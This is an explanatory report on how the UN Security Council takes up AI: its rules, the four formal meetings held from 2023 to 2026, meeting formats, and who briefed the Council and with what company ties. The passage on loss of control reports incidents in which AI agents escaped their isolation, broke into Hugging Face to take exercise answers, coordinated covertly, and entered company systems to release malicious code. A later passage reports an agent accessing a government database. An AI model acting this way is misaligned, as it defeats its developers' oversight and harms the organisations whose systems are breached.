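# Briefing the UN Security Council on AI: how meetings are proposed, who speaks, and what follows

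## The Security Council and how AI came before it

The Security Council is the United Nations (UN) body of fifteen states with the main responsibility for international peace and security. Between July 2023 and September 2026 it held four formal meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), and at each it heard from invited specialists before its own members spoke. Some specialists came from companies that build AI systems, others from universities and research institutes. Speakers at the most recent meeting, on 23 September 2026, included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of the most capable AI models. The head of Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where programmers share models, and the researcher Yoshua Bengio also spoke.

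The Council spends most of its time on wars and the peacekeeping missions and sanctions that follow. AI is a general technology, which makes it an odd subject for the Council, and members still disagree about whether it belongs there.

### What the Council is and what it can decide

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto a resolution by voting against it. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. When the Council met on AI in December 2024, the elected members were Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, the Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Switzerland, according to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). Because the United States and China, the two states that lead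 the world in AI, both hold vetoes, the Council cannot pass a resolution on AI if either votes against it.

The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month, and the state holding it shapes that month's programme. Each of the four AI meetings took place during the presidency of the state that convened it.

A resolution is the strongest document the Council can adopt. Under the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, though in many resolutions the Council only urges or recommends action. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It can then order sanctions, such as arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans, and, as a last resort, authorise force.

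The Council has used these powers for more than wars between states. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and set up a committee to monitor compliance. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, but imposed no sanctions. Nothing in the Council's practice rules out a decision about a technology, but it would be difficult to get the permanent members to agree on one.

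A presidential statement is weaker. All fifteen members agree on its wording, the president reads it out, and it records a common position without, as a rule, creating duties. One such statement touches on AI. Switzerland drafted it, the Council adopted it on 21 October 2024, and its subject was science, technology and innovation at large. In it the Council undertook to consider scientific advances more systematically, above all their effect on peace and security, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. (Security Council Report is an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work.)

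Unlike the Security Council, the General Assembly includes all 193 member states and gives none a veto. Each state has one vote, but the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations except on internal matters such as the UN budget. It has produced far more text on AI than the Council has. On 24 December 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, drafted by the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea. The resolution affirmed that international law applies in full to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views of the opportunities and risks. In August 2025 the Assembly settled the terms of a standing expert Scientific Panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance among all states. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according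 to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

With the Assembly this active, some Council members doubt that the Council should add anything. In August 2025, Security Council Report described two groups of members. One held that the Council must keep up with technology to anticipate threats. The other was wary of treating AI as a narrow security matter and preferred to leave it to the Assembly and specialised forums, partly to avoid duplication. Russia in particular worried that the Council would pre-empt two existing processes, one on the security of information technology and one on autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts has discussed such weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

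In September 2026, France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it puts expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses within easier reach in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, the Center on International Cooperation reports. This part of the case is easier to make because the Council has long dealt with weapons and the people who seek them. The argument gives less support to France's other proposed topic, AI systems that cause harm without anyone intending it. The Ebola precedent is closer to that topic because epidemics also cause harm that nobody intended.

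### What a briefing is

At a briefing, invited speakers inform the Council about a subject, and its members then respond. The Council invites them under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he had decided to "convoquer", or summon, the company heads. But rule 39 provides only for an invitation, which an executive can decline. Briefers do not vote or help draft whatever the Council may adopt.

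The December 2024 meeting followed the usual order of business. The members adopted the agenda, and Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, who was in the chair, invited two computer scientists under rule 39. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke first, followed by the two scientists. Blinken then gave the American statement, and the other members spoke after him. Governments do most of the talking at a briefing. In this case, the briefers had finished by page 6 of the 23-page record.

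The Council can hold a briefing without adopting a text, which the members must negotiate separately. Security Council Report's August 2025 list of the Council's documents on AI contained the records of the 2023 and 2024 meetings and the Swiss statement on science, which did not result from either meeting. At a counter-terrorism meeting on 11 September 2026, briefers were to cover militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, and the members were also due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carries UN News coverage of that day, describes the talks on the wording as reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology.

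### Frontier AI, agents and loss of control

Three terms recur in the meetings, above all in the latest one.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyse, while older systems each did a single job. The frontier models of 2023, when the Council held its first AI meeting, were far behind the most capable models by the time of the fourth.

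An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little or no human involvement. It receives a goal, then searches, writes and runs programs, checks the results and carries on, whereas a simple chatbot stops after answering a question.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer steer, constrain or stop an AI system. The phrase covers everything from one system temporarily escaping its operators to a lasting condition that nobody can reverse. Speakers do not always say which they mean.

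An episode from the summer of 2026 illustrates all three terms. Between 9 and 13 July, by Barrot's account, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to the exercise they had been given. The Center on International Cooperation, drawing on the UN's Scientific Panel, adds that these were agents working as a group and coordinating through an unauthorised message board. In a second set of incidents, versions of Anthropic's model Claude that were also supposed to have no internet access entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

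In these incidents, frontier models acting as agents exceeded limits that their developers had set. Whether that amounts to loss of control depends on where in the range one puts the threshold. The developers' constraints failed, but the Hugging Face episode ended within days and fell far short of a system that nobody can stop. Barrot concluded from the incidents that models acting outside their designers' limits are a real threat, and added that it would be naive to assume governments know of every case.

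### The meetings so far

The Council's formal meetings on AI as such are these.

| Date | Convener | Meeting and format | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | 9381st meeting, high-level briefing | Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks for International Peace and Security |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | 9821st meeting, ministerial-level briefing | Artificial intelligence |
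| 24 September 2025 | Republic of Korea | 10005th meeting, high-level open debate | Artificial intelligence and international peace and security |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial-level briefing | Artificial Intelligence and International Security |

A meeting is called "high-level" or "ministerial-level" when the convener hopes that ministers, presidents or prime ministers will attend instead of the usual ambassadors. In an open debate, states outside the Council can also speak. The 2024 and 2025 meetings fell under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a standing agenda item that the Council uses for broad themes. Placing AI under that item does not mean the Council has found, under Article 39, that AI threatens the peace.

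Other meetings have touched on AI among other subjects, including the counter-terrorism briefing of 11 September 2026 and the open debate of 24 November 2026 on conflict resolution and technological change. Members have also discussed AI in Arria-formula meetings, which are informal gatherings outside the Council's official agenda. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation, and Greece, France and the Republic of Korea organised one on 4 April 2025 on safe and trustworthy AI. At the April meeting, one member pointed out that Council committees have at times had to review new technologies periodically, and suggested that the whole Council could do the same.

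Each of the four conveners had its own AI diplomacy under way elsewhere. The United Kingdom was preparing to host the AI safety summit of November 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, mentioned the plan at the July meeting. The United States had launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023. The Republic of Korea co-hosted the first two international summits on responsible military AI, in 2023 and 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. These efforts help to explain why the subject has changed with the chair, though four cases are not proof of motive.

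In 2023 the subject was AI in general. The UN's press release on the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, records discussion of disinformation, surveillance, biological weapons, nuclear command, peacekeeping and economic development. The 2024 meeting had the broadest title of the four. By 2025 military use had become the main focus. According to a United Nations summary, the stated purpose of the Korean debate covered AI systems that support military or other decisions, weapon platforms that use AI, and generative models. The organisers asked states to describe their approaches to responsible AI, "including its application in the military domain". The UN press release *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* reports that several leaders spoke of current wars and that the president of Slovenia named Gaza,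 Sudan and Ukraine as testing grounds. The Republic of Korea had already helped to draft the Assembly's resolution on military AI nine months earlier.

The Center on International Cooperation calls the French meeting of September 2026 the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including possible loss of human control. Kilani (2026) reports in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* that Jérôme Bonnafont, France's ambassador to the UN, later described the meeting's subject to the Council as the malicious use of frontier models and the possible loss of control over them. One briefer had already spoken of human extinction in 2023, and another had listed loss of human control among the main risks in 2025. But in 2026 a convener made these risks the topic of a meeting and could point to recent incidents.

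The Council returned to military concerns two months later, at the November debate, when it discussed drones, AI-assisted targeting and disinformation. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) page for that day notes that a push by around 100 countries to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons had fallen short in Geneva the week before.

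## Proposing a meeting and choosing its format

A Security Council member can get a meeting on AI without much difficulty, and a member that holds the presidency can usually do so by choosing the subject and a date. Getting a decision is much harder, because permanent members can veto a decision but not a proposal to meet. This helps explain why the Council has discussed AI far more readily than it has agreed on anything about it.

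### Who can ask for a meeting

The Council still works under the provisional rules of procedure it adopted in 1946. The president calls a meeting whenever he or she thinks one is necessary (rule 1) and must call one if any member requests it (rule 2). For example, on 23 September 2025, the day before the Korean debate on AI, the Council held a high-level briefing on Ukraine at the request of its five European members, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Korean foreign minister chaired it, although the Republic of Korea had chosen AI as its theme for the month.

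States outside the Council have a weaker route. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any UN member bring a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction, to the Council's attention, usually by letter. In September 2022 Albania told the Council that it had broken off relations with Iran over a cyberattack on Albanian government systems, which Iran denied carrying out, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Such a letter enters the record but often leads to nothing more unless a Council member wants a discussion.

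A government could use the same route after an incident with an AI agent. On the day of the French meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Australia had no seat on the Security Council but could still have written to the Council.

Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council's attention any matter that he or she believes may threaten international peace and security. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza in December 2023. On AI, he has relied on public warnings instead, and Council members convened all four formal meetings. Companies, researchers and campaigners need a state to act for them.

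### Nine votes, and where the veto applies

If a member objects to a meeting, the president can put the agenda to a vote at the start. Under Article 27 of the Charter, this is a procedural matter, which needs nine votes in favour out of fifteen, and no member can veto it. To stop the meeting, at least seven members must therefore vote against or abstain. A resolution also needs nine votes, but a permanent member can veto it by voting against it, though not by abstaining.

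Three votes on other subjects show how the arithmetic works.

| Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to meet on Russian troops near Ukraine, 31 January 2022 | 10 | 2 (China, Russia) | 3 | The meeting went ahead |
| Whether to hold a briefing on human rights in Syria, 19 March 2018 | 8 | 4 (China and Russia among them) | 3 | No meeting, for want of one vote |
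| Resolution on climate change and security, 13 December 2021 | 12 | 2 (India, Russia) | 1 (China) | Failed on Russia's veto |

The climate resolution failed despite having more support than the Ukraine meeting. Blocking a meeting in a procedural vote may also achieve little, since in the Syrian case the UN human rights chief gave the briefing the same day at an informal meeting.

In 1945 the permanent members claimed a right to veto any decision that a matter is procedural, which would let them block a meeting with a second veto. But no permanent member has used this double veto for decades, and the Council has long treated the adoption of an agenda as procedural.

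Meetings on AI have not tested these rules. An unofficial transcript of the 2025 debate, the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, shows the president declaring the agenda adopted and then proposing the outside speakers, "there being no objection". Russia doubted that the subject belonged in the Council, but it would have needed six other members to help keep it out. It probably also had little reason to try, because it could put its doubts on the record by attending.

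### The month's programme and the concept note

The presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, so an elected member gets one or two turns in its two-year term. The Republic of Korea had two and used them to hold an open debate on cyber threats in June 2024 and the AI debate in September 2025.

Much of a president's month is already full, because mandates expire and reports fall due on fixed dates. *Programme of Work*, the calendar from the United Arab Emirates' UN mission for the country's June 2023 presidency, lists a breakfast for the ambassadors on the first day, a 10:30 meeting of the diplomats who coordinate the timetable, and consultations among the members on the month's programme at 11:30. The next day's business included an expiring authorisation on Libya and the mandate of the UN mission in Sudan.

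The president can use some of the remaining time for a meeting on a theme of its choice, which diplomats call a signature event. The Council has no regular reporting cycle on AI, so its attention to the subject depends heavily on whether presidents choose AI as their theme. Security Council Report describes the Council's engagement as sporadic and shaped by each presidency's priorities.

For a signature event, the president writes a concept note, sends it to the Secretary-General with a covering letter, and has the UN Secretariat circulate it as a Council document. The Korean letter is dated 18 September 2025, six days before the debate, and the British letter for the 2023 meeting is dated 17 July, one day before. Such short notice leaves governments little time to prepare unless their diplomats have already seen a draft.

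The note gives the convener's reasons for the meeting and the questions it would like speakers to answer. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four from the Korean note:

- How can states use AI, and guide its development, to advance peace and security?
- How can the Council help to ensure that AI complies with international law and supports work such as conflict prevention and peace operations?
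- What are the most immediate risks from the misuse of AI, and how can the Council address them with its existing tools?
- How can the Council strengthen the initiatives already under way at the UN and elsewhere?

Only one of these questions is about risks, and it concerns misuse by people, not systems that escape control. Yoshua Bengio raised that second risk in his briefing anyway, which he was free to do because a concept note does not bind the speakers. Members do not vote on the note, so the convener can be more pointed in it than in any text that needs the other fourteen members' agreement, but it commits nobody else.

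### Why AI comes under a general heading

A formal meeting needs an agenda item, and AI does not have its own, so conveners have used the standing item "Maintenance of international peace and security", as they did for the two open debates on cyber threats. The Council president then only has to add a subtitle. This also lets members who doubt that AI is the Council's business accept a single discussion without conceding that the Council should return to the subject.

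The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a paper on the Council and AI, argues that a new agenda item or a dedicated subsidiary body would require more consensus among the permanent members than exists. This is persuasive as a description of the politics, but the formal hurdle for an agenda item is lower. In December 2014 the Council added the situation in North Korea to its agenda by eleven votes to two, with China and Russia against. Supporters of an AI item could in principle do the same, though the Council would be unlikely to make any decisions under an item that the United States or China had opposed.

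A drawback of the general heading is that it does not require the Council to return to AI or the Secretary-General to report on it regularly. Efforts to have the Secretary-General follow up the Swiss statement of 2024 with analytical reports on scientific developments failed.

### Four formats compared

The convener also chooses a format, which determines who can obstruct the meeting and how freely people will speak.

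| Format | Who can block it | Who may speak | What is recorded | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal briefing | Seven members, by withholding their votes on the agenda | Council members, briefers and any other state the Council invites | Verbatim record and, if public, a webcast | Low, since most speakers read prepared statements |
| Open debate | Seven members, in the same way | The same, plus other UN members that sign up | Verbatim record and webcast | Low, with a long list of short speeches |
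| Arria-formula meeting | Nobody, though members can stay away | Anyone the hosts invite | No official record, but often a webcast | Varies with the audience |
| Informal interactive dialogue | In practice any member, since members agree to it beforehand | Council members and invited guests | Nothing official | Highest, since it is private |

The Arria-formula meeting is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador in 1992, who invited Council members to hear a Bosnian priest over coffee. It has become the usual way to raise technology. Spain and Senegal convened the first one on cybersecurity in November 2016. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings specifically on technology that Council members held between then and 2025. Nearly two-thirds were Arria-formula meetings, which it attributes partly to the political sensitivity of the subject.

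Timing may also affect the choice of format. When Albania and the United Arab Emirates held their meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, both were about to leave the Council and had already held their last presidency. They could no longer use a presidency to make AI the theme of a month, but they didn't need anyone's consent to hold an Arria-formula meeting.

France, one of the three hosts of the informal meeting in April 2025, held the Council presidency that month and could have called a formal meeting. The informal format allowed it to share the event with Greece and the Republic of Korea, and with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors from outside the Council. According to Security Council Report, most participating members welcomed further work on AI, and several wanted peacekeeping missions to adopt AI tools for early warning. Another member stressed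 sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Security Council Report does not name these members.

Two of the three hosts then convened formal meetings, the Republic of Korea five months later and France in September 2026. The April meeting may have helped them prepare, though both governments were already active on AI elsewhere.

Arria-formula meetings are informal, but diplomats do not necessarily speak frankly at them. Many are broadcast on the UN's web television, and diplomats then speak for the public as they would in the chamber. Members also disagree over whether meetings should be broadcast. In April 2023, the United Kingdom blocked the UN webcast of a meeting organized by Russia on Ukrainian children because one of the speakers was wanted by the International Criminal Court.

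An informal interactive dialogue offers more privacy. The Council's president chairs it outside the chamber, and members can ask a guest questions without creating a record. Peru used one in July 2019 to discuss drones. On 2 September 2026, the second day of France's presidency, the Council held one on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

The choice of a private format is curious. It would suit a sensitive topic, but the Council used it for what the Center on International Cooperation considers potentially the less contested side of AI, its value for the Council's own work. Three weeks later, the Council publicly discussed loss of control over AI. One possible reason is that a dialogue depends on agreement among members, which is easier to get for useful tools than for dangerous ones. France may also have wanted an audience for the warnings. Because the dialogue was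 private, outsiders cannot check what the guests claimed on 2 September or what any government replied.

### Who has asked the Council to take up AI

Most of the identifiable pressure has come from governments, which have wanted different things. In 2024, Switzerland wanted the Council to look at scientific developments before they cause a crisis. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term, Slovenia issued a joint statement with France, Denmark and Greece in which the four undertook to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate", UN language for keeping the matter under consideration. They took no position on how to govern AI. Allison Pytlak, in the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, considers this restraint useful because it lets interested members follow the subject without a fight over jurisdiction.

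Guterres has pressed for further measures, including binding rules on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, days before the General Assembly session opened, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

Outside the UN, research organisations that study the Council have made the clearest calls for it to act. Security Council Report argued in March 2026 that the Council needed to engage more regularly and proposed an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. A Council group on that subject first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues.

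AI researchers and campaigners have generally addressed governments at large or the General Assembly. Bengio told the Council in September 2025 that 200 experts, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had that week backed international red lines for AI. He used the Council to publicise the appeal, which could succeed without the Council's help. Also in 2025, an expert panel convened by former presidents of the General Assembly recommended that the Assembly hold a special session on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

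Companies have used the Council's invitations to pursue their own aims, but it is harder to find one that asked for a meeting. France initiated the 2026 session. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* reports that an OpenAI executive told reporters beforehand that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, would urge governments to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and for companies' safeguards.

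### Does AI fall within the Council's mandate?

Security Council Report explains that the Charter's main provisions concern effects, whatever the weapon or method. The Charter does not list what can endanger international peace and security. Article 34 allows the Council to investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. Finding a threat to the peace under Article 39 is above all a political judgement. No legal test therefore excludes AI, but members argue over whether the Council is a sensible place to deal with it.

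France's argument that AI spreads dangerous expertise has a strong precedent for chemical and biological weapons. In resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. If AI models give such groups real help with chemical or biological weapons, they contribute to a danger the Council has already regulated. The strength of the argument depends on evidence of how much the models help.

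The case for discussing loss of control needs a further argument. Before the French meeting, a European diplomat speaking anonymously to Reuters offered one, asking whether interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war. The diplomat said such issues "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate". An accidental war would certainly fall within it, but the incidents of July 2026 involved companies' computer systems and no military force, so they are only indirect evidence for this scenario.

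Russia has been the most consistent in questioning whether the Council should discuss AI at all. At the first meeting, in July 2023, its delegate argued that the subject needed a professional, scientific discussion that might take several years and was already under way in specialised forums. In September 2025 Russia again asked how AI, as an overarching theme, related to the Council's mandate.

Russia has not applied its own argument strictly. In 2014 it organised an open debate on peacekeeping that dealt partly with surveillance drones, and in 2024 it joined the consensus on the Swiss statement. It also has an interest in keeping the subject in the General Assembly, where it introduced the 1998 resolution that began the Assembly's work on information security, although that interest does not make its concern about duplication wrong.

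Climate change is the precedent that best supports Russia's position. The United Kingdom convened the Council's first debate on it in 2007, and China and many developing countries objected that the Council lacked the expertise and was encroaching on other bodies. The debates continued, and from 2017 the Council also mentioned climate risks in some resolutions on particular regions and missions, beginning with the Lake Chad basin. But members still disagreed about the Council's role in 2021, when Ireland and Niger proposed a general resolution and Russia vetoed it in the vote shown above.

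The analogy has limits. Climate change already had a treaty with nearly universal membership, so opponents could name another body that was negotiating commitments. Cybersecurity and autonomous weapons also have established forums. The complaint about duplication is weaker for the safety of frontier models, which has only the new Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can bind anyone.

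Epidemics are a more encouraging precedent for France. In 2014 the Council unanimously called the Ebola outbreak a threat to peace, after the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked the UN for help. The danger was centred in specific countries whose governments wanted outside action. Agreement on COVID-19 was harder, and the Council didn't adopt resolution 2532 until July 2020, largely because the United States and China argued over whether to mention the World Health Organization. In that resolution, the Council described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" peace and security, which stops short of an Article 39 finding.

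The Ebola case also shows that the Council can act on a threat that no identifiable actor caused. This is relevant to AI because, as the Center on International Cooperation observes, the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, which makes AI-enabled conflict awkward for it. In 2014, the Council faced a specific emergency, and no permanent member had a reason to object.

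Based on these precedents, the Council would be more likely to adopt a resolution on an AI incident than on AI as a general theme, if the incident damaged several countries and their governments sought help. Even then, a permanent member might object if its own company had built the system. Such an objection would not prevent a discussion, and after four formal meetings it is hard to argue that the Council is not allowed to hold one.

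### From plan to chamber: September 2026

France had many subjects competing for time in its month. Iran was expected to dominate when the French ambassador, Bonnafont, outlined the programme to reporters on 1 September, and France announced a vote on the panel that monitors sanctions on Iran, Hiru News reports. The informal dialogue on AI and conflict prevention took place the next day.

On 14 September, a French diplomatic source told journalists that the Council would hold a formal meeting on AI the following week. The date was still open, according to *Conselho de Segurança da ONU terá reunião sobre inteligência artificial* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas. The source spoke of an "existential threat" to world security and of risks to children. In the preceding weeks, heads of large AI companies had called for more regulation to slow the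 technology down. Also on 14 September, President Donald Trump dismissed talk of a threat to humanity as a sham.

Trump's hostility could not stop the meeting, because the United States had no veto over the agenda. Defeating the agenda would have taken seven members, and the United States would have counted as only one. It could have vetoed a draft resolution, but France kept to a ministerial-level briefing, which did not require the Council to agree on any text about AI.

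The timing helped attendance, since ministers were already in New York for the General Assembly. But a briefing, unlike the Korean debate a year earlier, has no open list of speakers, so Australia's disclosure on the day of the briefing did not automatically give it a place in the discussion.

Altman's participation became public in the week before the meeting. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), a French official said on 22 September that Bengio would speak first, followed by Altman. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face would then speak by video link.

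Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting on the afternoon of 23 September, where three company heads were among the invited speakers. He urged states to draw up common rules within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should be between governments.

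## Choosing the briefers: company executives or academic researchers

Three of the four outside speakers at the French meeting of September 2026 ran AI companies, while neither of the two at the Korean debate a year earlier did. The state holding the presidency largely decides whom the Council will hear, and no Council rule accounts for the difference. Outside speakers do not have to disclose what they might gain from the policies they recommend.

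### How an outsider gets into the chamber

Rule 39 does not define who is competent to brief the Council, and members have interpreted it broadly, so an invitation is little evidence of a speaker's expertise. In February 2023 Russia brought in Roger Waters, a founder of the rock band Pink Floyd, for a meeting on arms supplies to Ukraine. António Costa, the president of the European Council, addressed the 2025 debate on AI under the same rule, according to a United Nations summary. He could not speak under rule 37, which covers UN members outside the Council, because the European Union is not a state.

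The presidency usually approaches speakers itself, tells the other members whom it has in mind and announces the names at the start of the meeting. In 2024 Blinken named two people and added "It is so decided", according to the transcript in *9821st meeting* (2024) by Digital Watch, a Geneva-based site that follows digital policy. The Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, only referred members to a list in front of them.

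A member that objects to a proposed briefer can ask for a vote. As with a vote on the agenda, approval takes nine votes in favour, and no member has a veto. Russia lost such a vote in October 2020 while it held the presidency. It wanted José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to brief the Council on Syria. Three members voted for him, six voted against and six abstained. The Russian ambassador then read out Bustani's statement himself.

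No AI meeting has included a vote of this kind. Members may settle objections to a proposed briefer privately before the meeting.

Conveners have tended to choose at least one briefer with a tie to their own country. The United States invited two scientists who worked at American institutions. Yejin Choi, who briefed under the Korean presidency, told the Council that she grew up in South Korea. France invited Clément Delangue, a Frenchman. In 2023, Britain chose Jack Clark of Anthropic, a Briton who works in San Francisco.

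At the start of July 2023, the United Kingdom expected the briefers to be Demis Hassabis, who runs the London-based company Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures, according to Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023). By the day before the meeting, Security Council Report instead expected Clark and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The new pair had one businessman and one scientist rather than two businessmen, but it still combined a Western developer with a Chinese speaker. Britain may have cared more about including a Chinese speaker than about balancing industry and academia, though one substitution is weak evidence for this.

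### No duty to disclose interests

The Council's provisional rules do not require briefers to disclose anything, including their employers, shareholdings or research funding. Members learn about a speaker from the president's introduction, the concept note or whatever the speaker chooses to mention.

When the General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel, it required members to disclose conflicts of interest. That rule covers Yoshua Bengio as the panel's co-chair, but no equivalent rule applied to him or to the three executives when they spoke to the Security Council.

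Introductions have not always mentioned a briefer's company ties. Blinken introduced Yann LeCun as both chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He introduced Fei-Fei Li by her posts at Stanford University and her seat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. He did not mention World Labs, the AI start-up she had co-founded and was running, which had announced $230 million in funding three months earlier.

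In 2025 the president introduced Choi as a Stanford professor. Neither of them mentioned that she also held a research post at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Her advice seems to have run partly against Nvidia's interests. She argued that the field relies too much on ever more computing power, which Nvidia's chips supply, but she also asked governments to fund shared computing for universities and poorer countries. Council members could have weighed both points better if they had known about her Nvidia post.

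Bengio was introduced that day only as a Montreal professor, but he told the Council that he had launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. He then openly advocated for his own kind of work, saying the world needed many more such projects.

### Ten appearances by nine people

Ten outside experts' speeches make up the full list for the four formal meetings, leaving out UN officials and politicians.

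| Meeting | Speaker | Main affiliation | Other post or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jack Clark | Anthropic, co-founder | US government advisory committee on AI |
| July 2023 | Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | No known company post |
| December 2024 | Yann LeCun | Meta, chief AI scientist | Professor at New York University |
| December 2024 | Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University | Head of World Labs |
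| September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | LawZero, a non-profit |
| September 2025 | Yejin Choi | Stanford University | Research post at Nvidia |
| September 2026 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Co-chair of the Scientific Panel |
| September 2026 | Sam Altman | OpenAI, chief executive | |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic, chief executive | |
| September 2026 | Clément Delangue | Hugging Face, chief executive | Company due to be sold to Nvidia |

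The Security Council's official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), confirms the two names for 2023. The software that produced the Digital Watch transcript for 2024 mistook Jacob T. Schwartz, for whom LeCun's chair at New York University is named, for a third guest. Writing after the 2026 session, the Council's 10228th meeting, 尚 and 谭 name the same four speakers that a French official had announced the day before it.

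Companies and academia each account for five appearances when speakers are classified by main affiliation, but companies lead if anyone who holds a company post counts as a company speaker.

| Meeting | Main affiliation: company / academic | Any company post: company / academic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 2024 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| 2025 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| 2026 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Total | 5 / 5 | 7 / 3 |

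Only Zeng and Bengio had no known company post when they spoke. Counting LeCun as an academic because of his professorship would tilt the count the other way, to four company briefers and six academics. The even split therefore depends partly on how briefers are classified, but the rise in 2026 holds under every method.

Nvidia has never sent a briefer, but it had a tie to a speaker at two consecutive meetings. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face in September 2026. Nothing suggests that Nvidia shaped what Choi or Delangue told the Council.

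### Who was missing

Seven of the ten appearances were by people who worked for American institutions or companies, if the Franco-American company Hugging Face counts as American. Bengio, who worked in Canada, made two of the others, and Zeng, who worked in China, made one. Anthropic, Bengio and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI accounted for six of the ten appearances, two each. Li and Choi, both from the Stanford institute, were the only women.

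No expert from an organisation in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia has spoken at an AI meeting. Governments from those regions could speak at the 2025 open debate, but governments often know little about how a particular targeting system works or what it did to the people living under it. Slovenia's president named Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine as testing grounds, but the Council has not invited a researcher, doctor or investigator from any of them to brief an AI meeting.

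Campaign groups have also been absent. The United Nations programme for the 2024 meeting listed "one or more civil society representatives", and those who came were LeCun and Li. LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, fits that label poorly, because the UN normally uses "civil society" to mean voluntary organisations, unions and community groups, and counts business separately.

The Council has also not heard from an independent tester of AI models or an official from one of the government institutes that evaluate them. This is odd, because the Council is trying to learn how dangerous the models are, and testers have some access to them without profiting from their sale. It has not heard from a company that mainly sells AI to armed forces either, although military use dominated the 2025 debate. Google, one of the leading developers, came close to briefing the Council in 2023, with Hassabis, and has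 not briefed it since.

### Were DeepSeek and Moonshot invited?

Before the French meeting, several outlets reported that Chinese developers would take part. DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish powerful models that anyone can download. On the morning of 22 September, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic.

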